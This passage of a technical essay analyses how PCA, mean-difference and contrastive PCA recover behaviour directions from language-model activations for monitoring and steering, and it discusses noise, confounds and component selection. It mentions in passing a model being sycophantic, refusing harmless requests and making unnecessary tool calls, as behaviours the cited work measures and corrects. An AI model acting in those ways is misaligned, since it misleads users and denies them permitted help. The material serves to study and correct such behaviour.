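The mean difference is (2, 0) in all of these examples because the topic averages out. If the topic differed in the same direction in every pair, so that all the differences were (2, 1), the mean difference would be 27 degrees from the behaviour direction. Uncentred PCA would return the same wrong direction, and centred PCA would have no variance to work with. None of these estimators can separate the behaviour from a confound that is constant across pairs, so removing the confound requires better data.

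cPCA is blind to a uniform shift too, because it centres both datasets. Abid and colleagues prove an attractive property of their method: as the contrast weight α varies, the leading components it returns are exactly the directions that no other direction beats, where beating means having at least as much target variance and no more background variance, with a strict improvement in one of them. But a uniform shift adds to neither variance. Suppose the topic varies equally in both sets of runs. With α at 1 the two covariance matrices cancel and every direction ties. With α above 1 the topic gets a negative score and axis 1 does come first, with a score of zero, but so would any other axis on which the activations never varied.

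### Components that ignore the labels

Uncentred difference PCA and pair-centred PCA return the same components. Both keep the mean shift but ignore which run in each pair is labelled intact and which compromised. Swapping the labels in one pair changes the difference from δ to −δ, but *M* stays the same because (−δ)(−δ)ᵀ equals δδᵀ. A researcher could therefore swap the labels in a random subset of pairs and get exactly the same components. Burns and colleagues made good use of this, since they had no labels for which answers were true. A researcher who does have labels makes no use of them until the step that sets the sign.

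The method cannot distinguish a consistent shift from symmetric variation. Suppose the differences are (2, ±1) in one dataset and (±2, ±1) in another, with every combination of signs equally common. Both datasets have the same *M*, so axis 1 is the leading component in both, with 80% of the energy. But in the second dataset, giving in to the user raises the activation along axis 1 as often as it lowers it, so axis 1 is of no use as a sycophancy direction.

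A simple check is to project every paired difference onto the component *v* and count the signs. In the original example, all 200 projections have the same sign. When the topic variation is 3 and PCA returns the topic direction, they split 100 to 100. The representation engineering code in PandaGuard already counts the signs to orient the component, but it keeps only the majority sign and discards the counts.

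In uncentred difference PCA, the pairs used to calculate the component *v* can also test it, because the calculation ignores the labels. If the behaviour has no consistent effect and the pairs are independent, each pair's difference is equally likely to have a positive or negative projection onto *v*. With 200 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 115 to 85 would then occur about 4% of the time. A split of 120 to 80 would be good evidence of some shift, but *v* would still be a poor detector because it would order 80 of the 200 pairs wrongly.

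This shortcut does not work for the mean difference, because the mean difference uses the labels. Suppose 200 differences are pure noise in 4,096 dimensions. Each makes up 1/200 of the mean, which in so many dimensions is enough to tilt the mean towards each of them. The typical projection onto the mean is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so all 200 will almost certainly fall on the same side. For a mean difference, the count is meaningful only on pairs that were not used to calculate it.

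The eigenvalue itself also splits into two parts. For a component *v* with eigenvalue λ,

λ = (*v*·*m*)² + the variance of the differences along *v*

so (*v*·*m*)²/λ is the share of the component's energy that comes from a consistent shift. It is 100% in the first example and zero when PCA returns the topic. With noisy high-dimensional data the share is less reliable than the count, because even pure noise has a mean that isn't quite zero.

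Neither figure can show that the shift is sycophancy, since a consistent confound such as reply length would pass both checks.

### Sampling noise in 4,096 dimensions

The analysis so far has assumed exact averages, which would require unlimited pairs. With 200 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, noise alone can produce directions of large apparent variance. Statisticians study this with the spiked covariance model, in which the data have the same variance in every direction except for a few "spikes" where it is larger. *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (Paul, 2007) analyses this model when the numbers of dimensions and observations grow together in a fixed ratio. This describes activation data better than the textbook case, where the observations far outnumber the dimensions.

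In *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009), Johnstone and Lu studied the simplest case, where each observation is a fixed vector multiplied by a random number, plus independent noise of equal size in every dimension. They proved that the first component converges to the fixed vector if and only if the ratio of dimensions to observations goes to zero. If the ratio stays above zero, some error remains however large the dataset becomes. They explain that PCA maximizes variance over so many dimensions that it can always find a direction made partly of noise.

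For paired differences, let each δᵢ be the shift *m* plus noise of variance 1 in each of *d* dimensions. Write *s* for |*m*|², the squared length of the shift, and *g* for *d*/*n*, the number of dimensions per pair. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, analyse the SVD of a fixed matrix plus random noise, and the matrix *D* of differences fits their model if the fixed part is *m* repeated in every row. Translated into these symbols, their result for large matrices is that the squared cosine between the first uncentred component and the true shift approaches

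(1 − *g*/*s*²) / (1 + *g*/*s*)

provided that *s* is greater than √*g*. Below that threshold it approaches zero, and the component has essentially nothing to do with the behaviour. (Centred PCA gives zero on either side of the threshold, because it has removed the shift.)

The result for the mean difference takes only a line of working. Averaging *n* differences leaves *m* intact and reduces the noise to a vector of squared length about *d*/*n*, or *g*, which in a large space is nearly perpendicular to *m*. The squared cosine is therefore *s*/(*s* + *g*), or

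1 / (1 + *g*/*s*)

which is the PCA formula without the factor (1 − *g*/*s*²). That factor is always less than 1, so in this model the mean difference is always closer to the truth, and it has no threshold.

| Pairs | PCA, *s* = 10 | Mean, *s* = 10 | PCA, *s* = 4 | Mean, *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
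| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

These are squared cosines for *d* = 4,096. With 200 pairs and *s* = 10, PCA is about 59 degrees from the true direction and the mean difference about 55 degrees. With 2,000 pairs, the angles are 26 and 24 degrees. The number of pairs matters much more here than the choice of estimator, except near the threshold, where PCA fails and the mean difference is still somewhat informative. Even a value of 0.16 is far above the average of 0.0002 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

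PCA does worse because its first component is a weighted average of the differences, and the weights, including their signs, must be estimated from the data. The mean difference weights every pair equally, which is correct in this model. A companion formula in Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi gives a squared cosine of about 0.72 between the estimated weights and equal weights for 200 pairs and *s* = 10. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the same limit for the component as above, although it describes the model of Johnstone and Lu, in which the signal has a random sign in each observation. This agreement is expected from label blindness, since uncentred PCA does not benefit from the shift always pointing the same way.

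A shift with *s* = 10 is more than three standard deviations of the noise along its own direction, so a researcher who knew the true direction could order the two members of a new pair correctly 99.9% of the time. The PCA direction from 200 pairs is 59 degrees off but would still get about 95% of new pairs right, and the mean difference would get about 96%. A direction that is mostly noise can therefore still have high accuracy on held-out pairs. This may not matter for monitoring, but it could matter for steering, because roughly three quarters of the squared length of the vector added to the residual stream would be unrelated to the behaviour.

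The eigenvalues do little to show whether the leading component reflects a real shift. With 200 pairs and no shift, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the largest one in the sample is about 30.5. With *s* = 10 it rises only to about 33.5. Its share of the total energy rises from 0.7% to 0.8%, so someone looking at a plot of explained variance could easily take the first component for noise in both cases, or for signal in both.

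For a shift of this size, PCA needs more than *d*/*s*² pairs, or 41, to detect it. Zou and colleagues often used between 5 and 128 stimuli. If directions from so few examples work, then either the shifts in real data are much larger compared with the noise, or the noise occupies far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. *The statistics and mathematics of high dimension low sample size* shows that the accuracy of the estimated component depends on the number of dimensions divided by the product of the sample size and the size of the spike. A large enough spike can therefore compensate for a small sample. When the ratio approaches a constant above zero, the estimated component approaches a fixed angle from the true one.

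Johnstone and Lu propose a remedy for their own data, which include heartbeat recordings. They rewrite each signal in a basis where most of its entries are close to zero, keep only the entries with the largest variance, and run PCA on those. In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 1,024 observations, this kept 372 entries and cut the average squared error to about a thirteenth of ordinary PCA's. The method requires knowing a suitable basis beforehand. They used wavelets, which suit signals with sharp local features. The individual entries of a residual stream have no special status, as Barez and colleagues explain, so there is no reason to expect a behaviour to be concentrated in a few of them.

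### When the noise is uneven

Real activations are not isotropic: they vary more in some directions than in others. In data on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* plotted a first component of the differences that was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating the two kinds of run. If noise were equal in every direction, this could happen only with too little data, because a shift of any size would make its own direction the one with the most energy. The figures in the table are therefore unreliable predictions for an actual model and can be too high or too low.

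These estimates may overstate the number of pairs needed. The error in the mean difference depends on the total variance of the differences divided by *n*, which equals *d*/*n* when every dimension has variance 1. If only 50 dimensions had noise, each with variance 1, 200 pairs would give a mean difference with a squared cosine of about 0.98 instead of 0.33, still with *s* = 10. The noise in well-matched pairs could plausibly be limited to a few dimensions, because most of what varies between prompts cancels when the difference is taken.

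These figures may also be far too optimistic for PCA. Suppose *s* is still 10 and every direction still has unit noise, but the differences also vary along one topic direction with a variance of 12. The energy along the behaviour is only 10 + 1 = 11, so PCA returns the topic direction, and more pairs make it return that direction more precisely. The mean difference still converges on the behaviour because the topic averages to zero. In the isotropic model, the gap between the two estimators closes as the number of pairs grows, from 0.07 at 200 pairs to less than 0.02 at 2,000, but a single strong nuisance makes it permanent. This is the stronger mathematical argument for the mean difference, though it depends on how large the nuisance variances are in the contrast data people actually use, which is an empirical question.

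### Close eigenvalues

PCA finds a mixture of behaviour and topic when the two vary by similar amounts. In the two-dimensional example, if the topic variation is 2, the same size as the shift, and the topic splits exactly 100 to 100, *M* has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so PCA does not single one out. A real sample will rarely split so evenly. A split of 107 to 93, which is a typical imbalance for 200 coin tosses, makes the off-diagonal entry 0.28. That is enough to put the first component exactly 45 degrees from axis 1, half behaviour and half topic. A split of 93 to 107 would put it 45 degrees off on the other side. The mean difference is off by only 4 degrees in either case.

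With the original topic variation of 1, the same imbalance turns the first component by only 2.7 degrees. The two cases differ in their eigengap, the distance between neighbouring eigenvalues, which is 3 when the topic variation is 1 and zero when it is 2.

The Davis–Kahan theorem turns this into a general bound. Let *M* be the matrix the researcher would get from unlimited pairs, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … , and let *M̂* be the matrix from the sample. The size of the error, ‖*M̂* − *M*‖, is the most by which the matrix *M̂* − *M* can stretch a vector of length one. The usual form of the theorem compares the eigenvalues of one matrix with those of the other, which is awkward because the sample eigenvalues are themselves random. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the true ones. For the first component,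 the angle θ between the estimate and the truth satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖*M̂* − *M*‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂)

and for a later component the denominator is the smaller of the gaps on its two sides. In the example with topic variation 1, the error is 0.14 and the gap is 3, so the bound is 5.4 degrees, twice the actual rotation. Yu and colleagues show that a factor of two is as far off as the bound gets in a simple two-dimensional case of their own. They also show how badly things can go once the error exceeds half the gap. With true eigenvalues of 3 and 1, an error slightly larger than 1 is enough to reverse the order, and the estimated first component is then perpendicular to the real one.

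The Davis–Kahan bound is a worst case, and in high dimensions it is often too loose to be informative. In the isotropic model with 200 pairs and *s* = 10, noise alone makes the error about 29.5, while the gap is 10. The bound on the sine of the angle is then 5.9, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. The spiked model gives an angle of 59 degrees for the same data, but it assumes a particular kind of noise. Davis–Kahan is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for calculating how many pairs to collect.

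It also applies to subspaces, and there the relevant gap is a different one. Suppose the researcher keeps the first *k* components together. Two subspaces of the same dimension have *k* principal angles between them. If the columns of *V* and *V̂* are the two sets of components, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of *V̂*ᵀ*V*, and all the angles are zero if the subspaces coincide. In the form given by *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025), the largest angle Θ satisfies

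sin Θ ≤ 2‖*M̂* − *M*‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

The gaps inside the group have dropped out. Only the gap between the last component kept and the first one discarded remains.

Suppose the example also has a third axis, for reply length, with an eigenvalue of 0.5 against 4 for both the behaviour and the topic. An error of 0.28 could still turn the first component by 45 degrees, but the plane that contains the behaviour and the topic can tilt by 9 degrees at most, because the gap between the second and third eigenvalues is 3.5. If the error only mixes the behaviour with the topic, the two components rotate within the plane and the plane stays where it is. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that Davis and Kahan stated their theorem for subspaces to avoid the trouble that repeated eigenvalues cause, and that the bound on the angles is equivalent to a bound on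 the distance between the two sets of vectors after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

If the first two eigenvalues are close, labelling component 1 "deference" and component 2 "brevity" is risky, because a second sample of 200 pairs might return two different mixtures. Comparing the two samples one component at a time would suggest that the result had failed to replicate, while the principal angles could show that both samples gave the same plane. Rotating the components within that plane changes the effect of steering along component 1 alone, but it does not affect operations that use the whole plane. Ablating both components removes the same part of the residual stream whichever basis the software returns, and the squared length of a projection onto the plane, which Li and colleagues use as their error score, also stays the same.

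cPCA uses the matrix *T* − α*B*, whose error is at most the error in *T* plus α times the error in *B*. A large contrast weight α therefore amplifies the sampling noise of the background set. Changing α also shifts the eigenvalues relative to one another, so if two values of α give different directions, there may be a range between them where the two largest eigenvalues are close and the leading component is unstable.

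Keeping more components can also compensate for a wrong ranking. When the topic variation was 3, uncentred PCA ranked the topic first and the behaviour second, so a subspace with *k* = 2 would have contained the behaviour. This doesn't work for centred PCA if the shift is the same in every pair and perpendicular to the nuisance. The shift then has zero variance, so even keeping enough components to explain 100% of the variance would not capture it.

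## Choosing how many components to keep

When uncentred PCA ranked the topic first and sycophancy second, it was easy to see that keeping two components would recover the behaviour, because the example had only two dimensions. With up to 200 components from a real model, the researcher doesn't know where the behaviour ranks or whether it is spread over several components. If *k* is too small, the subspace may miss the behaviour, and if *k* is too large, the subspace will include noise and confounds that any steering or ablation will also act on.

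### Fixed ranks

The simplest rule is to keep only the first component, as Zou and colleagues do to obtain their reading vector. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on correcting a model's behaviour at its output stage, follows the same rule for its representation engineering baseline. The rule assumes that the behaviour has one dimension and that nothing else in the differences varies more than the behaviour does.

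Keeping a fixed number *k* of two or more components can capture the behaviour even when it isn't the top component, but researchers usually choose *k* to suit what they want to do with the components. Abid and colleagues typically keep two cPCA components, which is convenient for a scatterplot. For the images of digits over grass, they keep ten to reconstruct a digit without its background. A fixed *k* also makes it easier to compare layers or models, since principal angles are simplest to interpret between subspaces of the same dimension.

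### A share of the variance

An explained-variance threshold adapts *k* to the data, so it looks less arbitrary than a fixed number, but the thresholds vary widely. The neuroscience paper on chronic stress keeps 90% of the variance, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses 50%, and *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses 40%.

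Suppose that 200 paired differences are pure noise, equally strong in all 4,096 dimensions, so the right number of components to keep is zero. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large noise matrices, implies that a threshold of 90% of the variance would still keep about 171 of the 200 components. A 50% threshold would keep about 82, and a 40% threshold about 63. With 2,000 pairs of the same noise, reaching 90% would take more than 1,300 components. A behaviour such as sycophancy may therefore appear high-dimensional under such a threshold only because of the number of pairs.

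Adding a real shift with a squared length of 10 hardly changes the result, and the 90% threshold still keeps about 170 components.

The opposite error is likely if a few nuisance directions dominate. Suppose the differences have energy 60 along a topic direction, 25 along reply length, 6 along formatting, 5 along sycophancy and 4 spread over many other directions. A 90% threshold keeps the first three components, which hold 91% of the energy, and drops sycophancy. If the pairs are less well matched and the topic energy doubles to 120, the threshold keeps only two components. If better matching cuts the topic energy to 10, it keeps four, including sycophancy. The rule therefore drops the behaviour when the pairs are poorly matched, and the small subspace that results can falsely reassure the researcher.

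### Cutoffs based on noise

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares each eigenvalue with what noise alone would produce. The researcher generates many random datasets of the same shape as the real one, runs PCA on each, and averages the largest eigenvalues, the second largest, and so on. The rule keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed these averages. (A stricter version uses the 95th percentile.)

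Parallel analysis works much better than a variance threshold in the isotropic example. A shift of squared length 10 raises the largest eigenvalue from 30.5 to 33.5. In pure noise from 200 pairs, the largest eigenvalue varies by only about 0.2 from sample to sample, so parallel analysis easily detects the rise and keeps one component.

A common way to generate the random datasets is to shuffle the values within each column of the real matrix, which destroys the correlations between columns. This doesn't work for uncentred difference PCA because shuffling leaves the column means unchanged, so the mean shift is still present in the random data and raises the cutoff. Flipping the sign of each whole difference doesn't work either, because *M* doesn't depend on those signs. The researcher can instead flip the sign of every individual entry at random, which removes both the shift and the correlations.

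Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*, derive a cutoff for a different purpose. They assume a matrix made of a few real components plus independent noise of equal size, and ask which components to keep so that the result is as close as possible to the noiseless matrix. For *n* rows, *d* columns and noise of standard deviation σ, with *n* no greater than *d*, the rule keeps singular values above

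σ√*d* · √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

where β = *n*/*d*. (The number in the title applies to square matrices.) For 200 pairs in 4,096 dimensions with unit noise, this corresponds to an eigenvalue of 46.4. The component with eigenvalue 33.5 therefore fails, even though parallel analysis keeps it. A shift needs a squared length of about 24 to pass, and by then the component is within about 44 degrees of the true direction.

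The two rules give different cutoffs because detecting a component is easier than estimating it well enough to improve a reconstruction. The Gavish–Donoho cutoff is probably too strict for a researcher who wants a monitoring direction. The direction 59 degrees from the true one still ordered about 95% of new pairs correctly, and the researcher sets its length separately, so reconstruction error is not the relevant measure.

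Both rules also depend on what counts as noise. In real activations, topic, length and formatting produce strong correlations, so components that capture them easily pass both rules. Parallel analysis can show that a component is unlikely to be random, but not whether it represents sycophancy. If σ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value, assuming that most components are noise of equal size. When the eigenvalues fall steadily, as they often do in activations, the median is tiny compared with the first few, so the rule may keep dozens of components.

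### Tuning the rank on behaviour

The researcher can also try several ranks and keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most usefully. He et al. do this with centred difference PCA. They record the model's final state, just before the unembedding matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their compromised completions are the model's own refusals of harmless requests, unnecessary tool calls, and factual errors made under pressure from the user. To edit the state, they subtract its projection onto the subspace, multiplied by a factor they call the gain. The gain is unrelated to the contrast weight in cPCA.

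They tried ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with several gains, and chose the combination that performed best on questions set aside for development. The edit improved accuracy for all three models on all three tasks. At a gain of 2, ranks 1 and 2 helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came at ranks 4 and 8. In contrastive covariance steering, the rank is similarly tuned, along with a contrast weight.

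The choice depends on how the researcher scores behaviour. For refusals, He and colleagues accepted only settings that kept the model refusing unsafe requests at least as often as before on the development questions, which ruled out subspaces that made it agree to everything. For tool use, they maximised overall accuracy without such a limit. On Qwen3-4B, the chosen setting cut the rate of unnecessary tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9%, but it also cut the rate of necessary calls from 99.7% to 80.9%. A researcher who cared more about necessary calls might have chosen a different rank or a lower gain.

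Tuning the rank needs a fair amount of labelled data. The sycophancy task had 200 development questions, and an accuracy near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A two-point difference between rank 4 and rank 8 would not be good evidence that either is better. This uncertainty doesn't inflate the final scores, because they come from separate test questions, but it makes the chosen rank a poor estimate of the behaviour's true dimension.

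The same experiments suggest that, if the aim is steering, it is unwise to choose *k* by how well a classifier trained on the *k* coordinates predicts the behaviour. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues predicted from the state at the end of the prompt whether a tool was necessary, and measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The full state scored 0.939 and the eight coordinates of the extracted subspace scored 0.810, but eight random directions scored 0.711. Random subspaces predicted behaviour better as their rank rose, yet editing along them had almost no effect on the model, even when the edits changed the token scores by the same amount. Choosing *k* by classifier performance would therefore tend to give a larger value even if the extra directions were useless for control.

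### How much of the mean the subspace contains

On When2Tool, their tool-use task, He and colleagues measured how much of the mean shift survives centring. If the columns of *V* are the *k* components, the share of the mean difference that the subspace contains is

*q* = |*V*ᵀ*m*|² / |*m*|²

which is 1 if *m* lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular.

| Model | *q* at rank 4 | *q* at rank 8 |
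|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 67.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.0% |

These shares are far above chance, since eight random directions among Llama's 3,072 dimensions would contain only about 0.3% of the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, centred PCA could not detect a uniform shift, so the shift in these models must vary in strength from prompt to prompt, or some nuisance must point partly in the same direction. But the subspaces still miss a substantial part of the mean difference. In the Llama model, the mean difference is 49 degrees from the nearest direction in the rank-8 subspace, and doubling the rank from 4 to 8 recovered only another 5.6 percentage points.

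To avoid this loss, He and colleagues built what they call a mean-aware subspace. Its first direction is the mean difference, scaled to length one, and the remaining *k* − 1 are the leading centred components perpendicular to it. On When2Tool with the Llama model and a gain of 1, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.7% at rank 4, about the same as the 65.6% reached with eight directions without the mean. At rank 8, including the mean raised accuracy to 66.8% and the share of necessary tool calls kept from 94.0% to 97.5%.

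The gains are small and come from the model with the lowest *q*, the only one for which the researchers used this version. They don't claim that other models need it. They tentatively suggest that Llama encodes the switch into tool-calling mode along a stable mean direction, while the centred components reflect which tool it calls, with what arguments and in what format. They centre by default because a shift common to all pairs includes any constant difference in format or tone. Leaving out the mean removes any such confound along with the behaviour, and including it restores both.

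The same measurements help estimate how many dimensions the noise in real differences occupies. The seven centred components in the mean-aware subspace explain about 56% of the centred variation. If the noise were equal in all 3,072 dimensions, seven components from a few hundred pairs would explain only a few percent. The isotropic model is therefore badly wrong, at least for these final states averaged over whole completions, and a few directions account for most of the spread. This concentration makes the sample sizes people use more likely to be adequate, but such strong directions can also displace the behaviour from the top of the ranking.

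### Variance shares with other purposes

Vogels and colleagues steer with the mean difference and use PCA to decide how strongly to steer, so their 40% threshold does not select a behaviour subspace. They pool activations from prompts on which the model does and does not show the desired behaviour, and keep enough components to explain 40% of the variance. Within that space, they measure how far a steered activation lies from the activations that show the behaviour. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction relative to the data's spread in that direction. They then steer as strongly as possible without exceeding the 95th percentile of distances in the original data.

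They tested different shares on Gemma-2-2B across five datasets, and report similar results for the 9-billion-parameter version. Performance was highest and most stable between 30% and 42%. This range is the best of the four quartiles into which they divided the tested shares, so it locates the optimum only roughly. They attribute the decline at higher shares to distances becoming unreliable in many dimensions.

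Keeping too few components is also risky, because their formula for the steering strength can then permit a very large step. This can happen when the retained components barely overlap with the steering vector, so that adding the vector hardly changes the measured distance. Vogels and colleagues argue that PCA will preserve the separation between the two kinds of prompt if the variance between them dominates the variance within them. With pooled data, this condition fails when topic or phrasing is the strongest source of variation. Their 40% is a reasonable starting point for estimating distances, but it has no bearing on how many components of paired differences to keep.

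Sofroniew and colleagues used a variance threshold to choose how many components to remove. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. Some of the resulting vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough leading components to explain 50% of the variance, and projected these out of every emotion vector.

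A high threshold selects more components, so it risks discarding useful signal when those components are removed rather than kept. If neutral text varies along a direction that also carries part of an emotion, such as how formal or animated the writing is, removing that direction removes that part of the emotion. The choice seems to have mattered little here. The projection reduced fluctuations from token to token, and the qualitative findings also held for the original vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from the stories probably remain, as expected, because neutral transcripts can only reveal confounds that vary within them.

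### The contrast weight

The projection by Sofroniew and colleagues resembles a version of cPCA that puts an unlimited penalty on the leading background components and none on the others. Ordinary cPCA penalises every direction in proportion to its background variance, and the researcher must choose the contrast weight α as well as *k*.

Abid and colleagues try 40 values of α rather than committing to one. They space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000 and compute a subspace for each. They measure the similarity of each pair of subspaces as the product of the cosines of their principal angles, which is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if any direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other. They then use a clustering algorithm to group similar subspaces and keep the most central member of each group. In their experiments, this left three scatterplots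 to look at, plus the one from ordinary PCA.

An artificial dataset of theirs shows why one value may not be enough. It has 400 points in 30 dimensions, which can be split into halves in two independent ways. One split shifts ten features by 6, and the other shifts another ten by 3. The last ten features are loud noise. The background has the same loud noise, moderate variation in the first ten features and little in the second ten. Suppose the researcher keeps two components and knows the exact variances, taking the spreads that the paper gives as standard deviations. The results are then as follows:

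| Contrast weight α | What the two components show |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Noise only |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | The first split, and noise |
| 0.8 to 11 | Both splits |
| Above 11 | The second split only |

Neither split is more correct, and a larger α does not necessarily give a cleaner answer. The suitable range of α also changes with the data. Abid and colleagues show the result for an α of 28.9 when the target contains bone marrow cells from one leukaemia patient, and for an α of 3.5 when they add a second patient's cells to the target and keep the same background.

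The grouping procedure works well for exploration, where someone inspects the plots and recognises a pattern. It is less suited to extracting a behaviour direction automatically, because it selects solutions that differ from one another, whether or not they are correct. Half of the 40 values are above 10. If these all produce solutions that reflect the same sampling accident, those solutions will form a compact group, and the procedure will present it as one of the main solutions. Abid and colleagues warn that cPCA gives no measure of statistical significance and that its patterns need separate validation.

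### Directions the background never visited

Large values of α are particularly risky for language models because there are usually fewer background runs than dimensions. Even 1,000 intact runs leave at least 3,097 of the 4,096 dimensions with no measured background variance.

Suppose the compromised and intact runs are drawn from the same isotropic noise, with variance 1 in every direction, and there are 200 compromised runs. No direction has any real contrast, but with a very large α, cPCA will still find one along which the compromised runs have a variance of about 24 and the intact runs have none. A very large α also distorts a genuine behaviour direction. If that direction has the same background variance as any other, about 24% of its squared length lies in the 999 dimensions in which the intact runs vary. An unlimited α removes that part, which rotates the direction by about 30 degrees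 even without any sampling error in the compromised runs. In this example, an α of 100, the value used in *Skin-Deep*, would have nearly the same effect. Whether it does so in a real model depends on the number of background activations and on how unevenly they vary.

Most of the original demonstrations of cPCA avoided this problem because they had more background samples than features. Abid and colleagues used 5,000 background images of 784 pixels, 3,072 sensor readings with 23 measurements each, and 135 mice with 77 protein levels. For the leukaemia cells, they had 1,985 background cells and first reduced more than 32,000 genes to 500. The exception was a genetic study with 507 background people and 3 million variants. When discussing a nonlinear version of the method, they note that cPCA does not penalise directions in which the background has no variance, and that a large space of such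 directions makes the background ineffective. They left a remedy to future work.

An obvious regularisation is to add a small amount γ to the background variance in every direction, so that no direction appears to have none. In cPCA this changes nothing, because

*T* − α(*B* + γ*I*) = (*T* − α*B*) − αγ*I*

and subtracting the same number from every direction's score leaves the ranking as it was. Shrinking *B* towards a multiple of the identity matrix, a standard way to stabilise a covariance estimate, is no better, since it has exactly the same effect as lowering α.

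The added variance does make a difference if the method divides by the background instead of subtracting it. The leading direction then maximises

*v*ᵀ*Tv* / *v*ᵀ(*B* + γ*I*)*v*

and an unvisited direction no longer gets an infinite score. If λ is the largest value of this ratio, the direction that attains it is also the first cPCA component for α = λ, so choosing γ amounts to choosing α indirectly. The advantage is that γ has a concrete meaning, as the smallest background variance the researcher is prepared to believe. It is only a partial remedy, because in the noise example with γ at 1, an accidental direction would still appear to vary about 24 times as much in the target.

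Generalized contrastive PCA (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues) removes α by dividing the difference between the target and background variances by their sum. This avoids tuning α but doesn't settle how many components to keep. Any direction with some target variance and no measured background variance scores exactly 1, the maximum, so with few background runs many directions tie for the top score.

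Reducing the dimensions first is more effective. If the researcher projects all the runs onto 50 directions chosen from separate data, 1,000 intact runs are enough to estimate the background variance along each direction reasonably well. However, the projection must preserve the behaviour, so the researcher has to choose a rank before choosing α, with the same difficulties as before.

Whatever the method, researchers can check a direction by measuring its variance in compromised and intact runs that were not used to find it. In the noise example, the apparent variances of 24 and 0 would both be close to 1 in the new runs. Researchers can also use this check to compare values of α, as long as they keep a further set of runs for the final estimate.

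## Experiments that plant or vary a confound

A direction can keep its variance in new runs even if it is unrelated to the behaviour, because topic and length vary in those runs too. To find out what a direction represents, some researchers add a confound to the data, or change how often one occurs, and check whether the extracted direction tracks the behaviour or the confound.

### Banana and Shed

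Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, planted a confound to test the truth-finding methods of Burns and colleagues. They made two texts from each film review, one in which the review was labelled positive and one in which it was labelled negative, so one text in every pair was right. They then added a random word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

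They ran the texts through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 30 of 80. They standardised the "positive" and "negative" texts separately, as Burns and colleagues had done, and took the paired differences. One of their classifiers, difference PCA, sorted the reviews by the sign of the first component.

The methods that use no labels recovered the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means, a clustering algorithm, sorted the reviews by the planted word instead. The results of contrast-consistent search varied across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting values, and many of the runs separated Banana from Shed perfectly. The activations still contained the sentiment, which was visible in a plot of the first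 three principal components, though less prominent than the planted word.

This result seems odd at first, because both members of a pair end in the same word. If "Banana" added the same vector to every activation, the subtraction would cancel it. The word must therefore have changed the difference between "positive" and "negative", which pointed one way in the Banana pairs and another in the Shed pairs. Matching the two members of a pair on a property doesn't remove this kind of interaction.

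However, the experiment changed the reading position as well as adding a distraction, because the last token belonged to the label in the original texts and to the planted word in the modified texts. A second experiment avoids this problem. Farquhar and colleagues told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, and inserted a randomly chosen opinion from her before each review's label. The unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion. The interaction is easier to understand here, because the label matches her opinion in one member of each pair and differs from it in the other. They note that the direction might only register whether the two words match, rather than represent her opinion.

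The planted distraction did not always mislead PCA. On a task of classifying encyclopedia texts by topic, the planted word was only Chinchilla's second component, and PCA still found the right answer. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect on this model only when the prompt stated it five times. A subtler prompt explained that Alice refuses to answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies, but PCA and k-means remained accurate. The PCA results fit the mathematics, in which a nuisance displaces the behaviour only if it contributes more to the spread of the differences.

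The planted words were random, so they were equally common in both kinds of review, and their effect would largely cancel in a mean difference computed with labels. The experiment therefore tests ranking by variance, not the mean difference.

### Datasets with two contrasts

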